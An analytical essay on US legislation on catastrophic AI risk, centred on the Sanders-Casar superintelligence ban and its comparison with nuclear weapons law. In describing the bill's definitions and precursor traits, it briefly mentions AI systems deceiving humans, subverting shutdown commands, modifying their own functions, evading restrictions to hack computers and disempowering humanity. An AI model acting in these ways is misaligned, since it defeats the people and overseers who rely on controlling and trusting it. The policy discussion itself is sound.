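Congress has not passed a law on catastrophic AI risk, so federal policy rests on executive orders and agreements. In an October 2023 order, President Biden directed agencies to study dangerous models and arranged for their developers to share test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to attach conditions to some federal funding, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the three state laws on frontier models remain law.

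Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for advanced models and ruled out mandatory licensing. A developer may submit a new model to the government, and the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government exclusive access for up to 30 days before a wider release, which could allow officials time to repair vulnerable systems. But a company that fears a bad result can decline to take part, and outsiders cannot check the classified tests.

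The administration has been stricter in practice than the order suggests. In the same month, the Commerce Department required export licences for certain Anthropic models and allowed their release only to specified trusted partners. The government can thus restrict a model through export law, which Congress wrote for other goods, while rejecting a licensing system with published safety standards.

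On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The title is misleading, because an order issued the same day told federal agencies to call AI in general "Super Intelligence". According to AP, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

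The accord could still change how the companies behave if they publish what their auditors find. It might also gain some legal force indirectly, through California's SB 53. If a signatory falsely claimed that an outside auditor had approved its safeguards against catastrophe, the state's attorney general could argue that the claim violated that law. A company that admitted it had never hired an auditor would break its promise under the accord, but it would not violate SB 53's ban on false claims.

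### Should people who fear catastrophe support imperfect bills?

Law scholars Kevin Frazier and Peter Salib debated New York's RAISE Act in 2025, before the state weakened it. Both accepted that advanced AI might cause large disasters and that narrow laws to prevent them could be justified, but Frazier opposed the bill. Salib replied in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025) that people who share this concern keep rejecting the laws that would address it.

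The version they debated required developers that spent at least $100 million on training to write a safety plan and implement "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disasters that would kill more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost $10 million to $30 million.

Salib summarises Frazier's four main objections. The fines might be too small to matter to large companies and too large for small ones. New York's attorney general had limited staff and might use them badly. Words such as "appropriate" were ambiguous, and there might be too few qualified auditors.

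Salib did not deny these problems but pointed out that they affect almost every law. All regulators have limited budgets, and any fine hurts a small company more than a large one. Vague terms even help when nobody yet knows the best precautions, because they let a company choose the measures that least harm innovation. He thought the bill handled these problems fairly well, since few start-ups can spend $100 million on training and those that can are able to write a safety plan.

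Frazier and Salib's other dispute was about Congress. Frazier preferred a national law and supported a ban on state AI laws. Salib agreed that a single good federal law might be better, but saw no sign that one was coming. He argued that the first state law on AI catastrophe could not create a confusing patchwork, because no others were in force yet, and that later states could copy it. If conflicting laws did appear, Congress could still override them.

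Events have supported much of this argument. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Congress has since passed no law on catastrophic risk, and Illinois did copy earlier state laws. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, SB 315, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reports. If supporters of regulation had waited for a federal law, no American statute would yet require developers to report critical safety incidents.

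But New York amended the bill that Salib defended, removing the duty to implement appropriate safeguards. Frazier had found that term, among others, unclear, but it was also the main provision that would have made developers reduce the danger. Clear rules about documents are easier to write than clear rules about safety, so legislators who try to meet objections like Frazier's may produce a precise but weak law.

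Copying also spreads mistakes. Three states define a critical safety incident the same way, so all three may miss an event like the attack on Hugging Face. If Congress adopted their template and barred stricter state laws, only another act of Congress could correct the definition. People who fear catastrophe have good reason to support these laws for the information they produce, as long as states remain free to demand more.

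## What would a law modelled on nuclear weapons control do?

The Atomic Energy Act is the main American law on nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Its nearest counterpart for AI is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause work on other advanced AI, and later allow that work only under licence. Its stages of approval resemble those in nuclear law, but its definitions cover abilities that researchers still have trouble measuring, whereas the Atomic Energy Act covers materials that a laboratory can identify.

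### The Atomic Energy Act

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made atomic energy a government monopoly. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the wartime bomb programme from the army. It owned all the fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants able to produce it, and companies could take part only as its contractors. The Act's secrecy rules were so strict that they shut out Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs.

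In 1954 Congress rewrote the Act so that private firms could run reactors under licence, though nuclear weapons remain a government monopoly. A company traditionally needed one permit to build a power station and another to operate it, so officials could examine the design before construction and the finished plant before it started up. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964, when Congress allowed companies to buy it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing in 1975, keeps inspectors at every working nuclear power station and can revoke a licence.

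The Act also restricts all data on the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because the restriction applies as soon as someone has the idea, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Anyone who passes the information on in order to injure the United States can go to prison for life.

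This system works because people can find out whether they are handling something the Act covers. The central category, "special nuclear material", consists of plutonium and of uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235. The regulator can add another material only with the president's written consent and after notice to Congress.

### What the bill would ban, pause and license

The bill would make it illegal to build or deploy superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

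A further ban would take effect much sooner. It covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article based on the bill's text, reports that the bill lists six such traits and that any one of them would make a system illegal. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names others, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use at a company.

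The bill imposes an immediate pause on other advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, much as a power company needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it.

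The condition for ending the pause sets no date and depends on people who may not want the department to succeed. If a president nominated no secretary, or Congress provided no money for staff, the pause would continue indefinitely. A senator who wanted to stop AI development could vote for the bill and then against the department's budget. Congress could prevent this by setting an end date for the pause or by giving an existing agency the power to issue temporary rules.

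The department would monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycles. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from other systems and the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the law could lose its charter and intellectual property. The sponsors also promise a "corporate death penalty", under which the state would dissolve the company. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

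Destruction would be harder to enforce for an AI model than for a reactor or a warhead. Officials could watch a company erase its copy, but they could not be sure that no employee, customer or thief had kept another.

### How the bill changed in September

Sanders and Casar announced the plan on 3 September, before they had published a bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, gives their reasons, which include the July attack on Hugging Face and AI companies' past promises. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" if its technology outgrew its safeguards, and Anthropic and Meta had said similar things. The sponsors presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises.

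*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from that day, defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors had narrowed this definition by 23 September, when Sanders introduced the Senate bill. The press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* describes a system that *exceeds* human performance across *most* domains. The House bill followed on 24 September.

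The change matters because a model that did as well as people at many kinds of office work, as some 2026 models arguably do, could have met the first definition. The sponsors also slightly broadened the second definition of superintelligence. It had covered AI able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government, and they added AI able to destroy humanity. They also replaced the "federal AI regulatory body" with a named cabinet department.

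On 3 September the sponsors mentioned "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" as part of the ban on superintelligence. The bill as introduced lists precursor traits separately. So although the definition of superintelligence became narrower, the bill as a whole may cover many existing models.

### Are the penalties like those for nuclear weapons?

The sponsors say 20 years in prison is "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". American law has several such penalties, and only one has the same 20-year maximum.

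| Offence | Prison sentence |
|---|---|
| Knowingly taking part in the development of an atomic weapon without authority (42 U.S.C. 2272(b)) | 25 years to life |
| Wilfully handling nuclear material or running a reactor without a licence (42 U.S.C. 2272(a)) | Up to 10 years, or up to life with intent to harm the United States or help a foreign nation |
| Helping the nuclear or other WMD programme of a foreign terrorist power (18 U.S.C. 832(a)) | Up to 20 years |
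| Developing or possessing a radiological weapon without authority (18 U.S.C. 832(c)) | Any term up to life |
| Violating the superintelligence bill | Up to 20 years |

The *minimum* sentence for secretly working on an atomic bomb is thus five years longer than the bill's maximum. TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi* reports that Sanders wrongly said the bill's penalty was the same as the one for illegally producing nuclear weapons. The sponsors' written claim that the penalties are similar is defensible only if it refers to section 832(a), which punishes people who help terrorists or the governments that sponsor them.

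The bill is stricter than nuclear law about the offender's state of mind. Prosecutors in a nuclear case must prove that the defendant acted knowingly or wilfully, while the bill would punish recklessness, which usually means ignoring a serious risk one knows about. Suppose a chief executive reads an internal memo warning that a new model may be able to automate AI research, and approves further training without ordering a test. She does not know the model has the banned trait, but a jury could still find her reckless.

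A recklessness standard makes some sense for AI, because a rule that punished only knowing violations would reward executives who avoided finding out what their models could do. The bill also seems to spare junior staff, since Tom's Guide writes that the criminal penalties apply to certain company decision-makers and to people unaffiliated with a company. But a 20-year sentence for recklessness is fair only if the person could have known what the law prohibits, which depends on how the bill defines its terms.

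### Three milder designs

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which also looks after the American nuclear arsenal. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, testers would run classified evaluations and try to defeat each model's safeguards at least as hard as real attackers would, and a company that deployed a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

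Companies would have to take part in the programme but would not have to pass its evaluations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, praises the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* because developers would have to tell the government essentially everything about a system before deploying it. The department would check systems for loss of control, weapons potential and threats to critical infrastructure, then give Congress a plan for permanent oversight. It would also have to consider options for extreme cases, including nationalisation. A later Congress would decide whether to adopt any of these measures.

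S. 2938 also has a stricter test for superintelligence. Its text, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), requires a system to have *all* the listed characteristics, such as operating autonomously for long periods, or to be easily modified to have them. Misapplying this definition would also do less damage than misapplying the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, because S. 2938 uses the term to decide what officials should study rather than whom prosecutors should charge.

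Anthropic's proposal gives officials more power over an individual model. In his essays of June and November 2026, Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests by outside experts and a government power to block a release, patterned on aviation regulation. This resembles the approval stage of the Sanders-Casar bill, but development would continue while the government built up its expertise. The main difference is what happens when officials do nothing. A company can release its model if they have only a power to block, but has to wait if the law requires their approval. An understaffed regulator would therefore let dangerous models through if it could only block releases, and delay safe ones if it had to approve them.

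Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed the mildest of the three designs. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), is a broader bill whose first title covers the governance of frontier AI. Like the state laws, the audits, evaluations and incident reports in that draft and in their later FRONTIER Act would mostly inform officials about what the companies are doing.

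### One model under six sets of rules

Suppose a company trains a model using 3 × 10^25 operations. It sells the model to employers, who use it to rank job applicants, and to laboratories, which use it to plan biology experiments. The model gives older applicants lower scores. It can also help a trained biologist design a dangerous virus, though nobody has tested for this yet.

The training compute is three times the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill and the EU AI Act, but less than a third of the threshold in S. 2938 and SB 53.

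| Rules | Do they cover the model? | What would the company have to do? | Which present harms would they miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar bill | Yes | Stop development during the pause, then obtain a charter and approval; remove the weapons capability or give up the model | Age discrimination; deepfakes made with small models |
| S. 2938 | No | Nothing | All of them |
| Anthropic's proposal | Only if Congress sets the threshold low enough | Submit to outside tests, after which the government could block the release | Age discrimination, unless the tests include it |
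| FRONTIER Act | Probably only if the company is one of the largest developers | If covered, disclose its safety practices, undergo evaluation and report incidents | Age discrimination, which it would leave largely to other laws |
| California's SB 53 | No | Nothing | All of them |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the company sells in Europe | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce systemic risks; from December 2027, also meet the duties for hiring systems | Age discrimination until December 2027; the Act gives victims no claim to damages |

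The Sanders-Casar bill deals most firmly with the virus. Because help with biological weapons is a precursor trait, the company could not even keep the model on its own computers. It could presumably remove the capability under the department's supervision and then apply for approval. The bill might do nothing for the older applicants. The tasks its sponsors list for the department concern dangerous capabilities, so officials could approve the model without checking how it ranks people over 50. The department might later write rules on discrimination, but it would first have to decide that its mandate covers them.

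SB 53 and S. 2938 would not require the company to do anything about either danger. If it had used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the model, both would apply. SB 53 would require it to report on the model and, if its revenue exceeded $500 million, to follow a published safety framework. S. 2938 would require it to submit the model to the Department of Energy, whose testers would probably look for the virus problem. Neither would require the company to correct the scores.

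The EU AI Act is the only one of the six that clearly covers both dangers, since it regulates models based on their abilities and hiring systems based on their use. Its hiring rules apply regardless of training compute. If a competitor built a discriminatory hiring tool with a thousandth of the computing power, none of the American measures in the table would cover it. A rejected American applicant would have to rely on the laws that Derek Mobley is using against Workday.

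If Congress passed only the Sanders-Casar bill, it would therefore leave much of the present-harms agenda unaddressed, so the bill's supporters cannot offer it as a complete law on AI. This gap does not count against the bill as a measure to prevent catastrophe, because nuclear law does not deal with discrimination by power companies either.

### Can anyone tell what the bill prohibits?

In his debate with Max Tegmark, Dean Ball argued that any workable definition of superintelligence would also cover systems people want, such as one that has solved the open problems of mathematics and reasons about law better than any lawyer. The bill's first definition has this fault, because it would outlaw a system that exceeded human performance in most domains even if the system were harmless and had already cured several diseases.

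The bill's second definition is closer to Tegmark's approach of naming unacceptable harms, since it covers systems that could destroy or disempower humanity. TRT Haber reports that ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, praised this choice because Congress would not have to predict how such a system would work. The definition leaves useful systems alone, but it is difficult to apply. The Food and Drug Administration, Tegmark's model for a regulator, can have a new medicine tested on a few volunteers before thousands of people take it, but nobody can safely run a small trial to see whether a machine could overthrow a government. Officials would have to infer the answer from tests of separate abilities, such as hacking and deception.

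The precursor traits are easier to test for, but they cover too much. Reason observes that the bill's sponsors described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list, so by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies already use. Caleb Max, who heads the National Artificial Intelligence Association, an industry group, similarly told reporters that some executives could claim to have already crossed the bill's threshold, which would make it a ban on AI in practice.

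A supporter could accept this and say that these abilities are the danger, so the law should remove them now. That position is coherent, but it has drawbacks that are not obvious from the bill's title. Mozilla would lose Anthropic's Mythos models, which it uses to find and repair flaws in Firefox. Safety researchers who train small models to deceive in order to learn how to detect deception would be committing a crime unless the law exempted them.

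Courts might also refuse to enforce parts of the bill. Under the Constitution, a criminal law must be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it prohibits. "Could lead to" superintelligence is a poor test by that standard, because experts disagree about what could lead to it. Max called the penalties badly defined and probably unconstitutional. The six listed traits would make the test clearer if the list is complete, but people could still dispute what "greatly accelerate" means.

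Congress could borrow a remedy from the Atomic Energy Act, under which the regulator has to add a new material to the controlled list before possessing it can be a crime. Congress could likewise require the department to test a model, find in writing that it has a banned trait, and give the company a short time to comply. Only an executive who ignored such a finding would risk prison. A company could avoid a finding by hiding its models from the testers, so hiding them would have to be a separate offence.

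Ball's other objection, that no manufacturer can prove a negative, applies to the approval stage. The objection is weaker if the department publishes the tests in advance, because a company would then only have to pass them. Officials would still have to work out which tests reveal a dangerous model.

### Would a ban help China?

The Atomic Energy Act did not stop other countries from building the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, three years after Congress passed the act, and Britain followed in 1952. Casar acknowledged in September that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. If Chinese developers are only months behind, a year-long pause could let them take the lead.

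The bill requires the new department and the State Department to seek agreements against superintelligence, and it supports export controls meant to keep other countries from building it. However, the American pause would start at once, whether or not China agreed to anything. American negotiators would then have less to offer in exchange for Chinese concessions, because the United States would already have paused. Congress could instead apply the ban on superintelligence immediately and make the length of the pause depend on what other countries do.

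Tegmark has argued that China's leaders have their own reason to prohibit superintelligence, since a machine that nobody controls would threaten the Communist Party's power as much as anyone else's. If he is right, an American ban on uncontrollable systems would put the United States at little disadvantage against China, because neither country could use such a system to win. The argument is much weaker for the 10^25 pause, which would stop work on many systems that their owners can control and that armies and companies find useful. President Trump evidently does not believe that superintelligence would escape its owner's control, since Roll Call quotes him as telling the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

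### The limits on restraining publication

No court has fully tested the information controls in the Atomic Energy Act. In 1979 the government asked a federal court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had worked from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants.

American courts rarely allow such a *prior restraint*, an order that forbids someone to publish. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren nevertheless granted a temporary order. He reasoned that a mistake in the magazine's favour could contribute to a nuclear war that would leave nobody with any rights to protect. About six months later, a newspaper in Madison printed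 a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, the magazine published the article, and no appeals court ruled on the order.

The case is a weak precedent for secrecy about AI. Warren relied on a specific statute and on officials' evidence about a weapon that had existed for decades. In an AI case, the government would have to explain how a paper on training methods could lead to a machine that nobody has built. Much of the relevant knowledge about AI is also already public, and in 1979 one letter was enough to defeat the order.

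The Sanders-Casar bill seems to avoid most of this problem, because it regulates AI systems and the sponsors' summaries contain no ban on publishing research. But it therefore leaves out one of the main parts of nuclear control, so an American scientist could still publish a method for making superintelligence cheaper to train, and a laboratory abroad could use it.

Open-weight models are a harder case. Tom's Guide reports that the bill forbids distributing superintelligence, and a person who posts a model's weights online is distributing the model. Someone charged with this could argue that the weights are speech. Federal appeals courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, but in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) one upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A court could treat weights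 the same way, since people use them mainly to run a model and can learn little by reading them. Congress would then have much more freedom to restrict the release of a dangerous model than to restrict a paper about it.

### Who would control the licences?

Ball also warned that a ban would give an approved group of researchers a dangerous monopoly. The nuclear precedent shows that governments can hold such a monopoly for decades without losing civilian control. But unlike nuclear weapons, advanced AI could help a government read citizens' messages or run an election campaign. A government that controlled the only such systems could use them every day, against domestic opponents as well as foreign enemies.

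The sponsors' summaries say that "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence and mention no exception for the state. If the final text also has no exception, the bill avoids the worst form of the monopoly Ball describes. For systems below that level, however, the department would decide which companies may operate. A president could reward a friendly company with a quick approval or threaten a critic's charter. The Commerce Department's June order restricting Anthropic's models shows how much one such decision can affect a company.

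Nuclear regulation has some protection against such abuse. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with staggered terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. A president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will, so a commission would be the safer choice for AI licences. It would not guarantee protection, since President Trump dismissed one of the nuclear commissioners in June 2025. Congress could add further protection to any of the proposals by requiring published standards, written reasons for each refusal and quick appeals to a court.

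Kevin Frazier, the law scholar who opposed New York's RAISE Act, would avoid part of the problem by relying on independent verification organisations. He credited Sanders and Casar with recognising that Congress must act quickly, but thought their bill neglected this alternative. Private verifiers would spread the power more widely, but they would compete for the companies' business and might be lenient to win it.

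### Prospects after the November elections

When Sanders introduced the bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a "more measured approach".

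The Democratic victory on 3 November improved the bill's chances, but not enough for it to pass as it stands. Both versions are still in committee and will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, as will S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the Democrats will have 56. They would need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat voted for the ban, and a unanimous Democratic vote is unlikely because many Democrats prefer supervised development.

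Trump could then veto the bill. To override him, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. With 259 House seats on the current count, the Democrats would need 31 Republican votes there and 11 in the Senate. Trump is unlikely to sign the bill, since he told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

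Casar has already narrowed his immediate goal. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and suggested that some Republicans might support it. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

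The narrower bill would have one clear advantage: people with very different views already want some rule on recursive self-improvement. Casar would forbid it, Amodei would slow it down, and Trahan reportedly wants audits for it. But Casar would have to define the term, which the September bill uses only once and leaves undefined. If the definition covered every use of AI in AI research, the bill would outlaw much of what the leading laboratories do now. If it covered only systems that improve themselves with no human involved, a company could comply by having one engineer approve each step.

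Some Republicans want more regulation than the president does. Besides Hawley, they include Senators Thune and Cruz, who have worked on a bill to block unsafe models. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up the pending bills on AI oversight. Mandatory testing, perhaps with a power to block releases, therefore has a better chance in the new Congress than prohibition. Even that would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority, so supporters may try to attach it to a bill he wants to sign, such as the annual defence bill.
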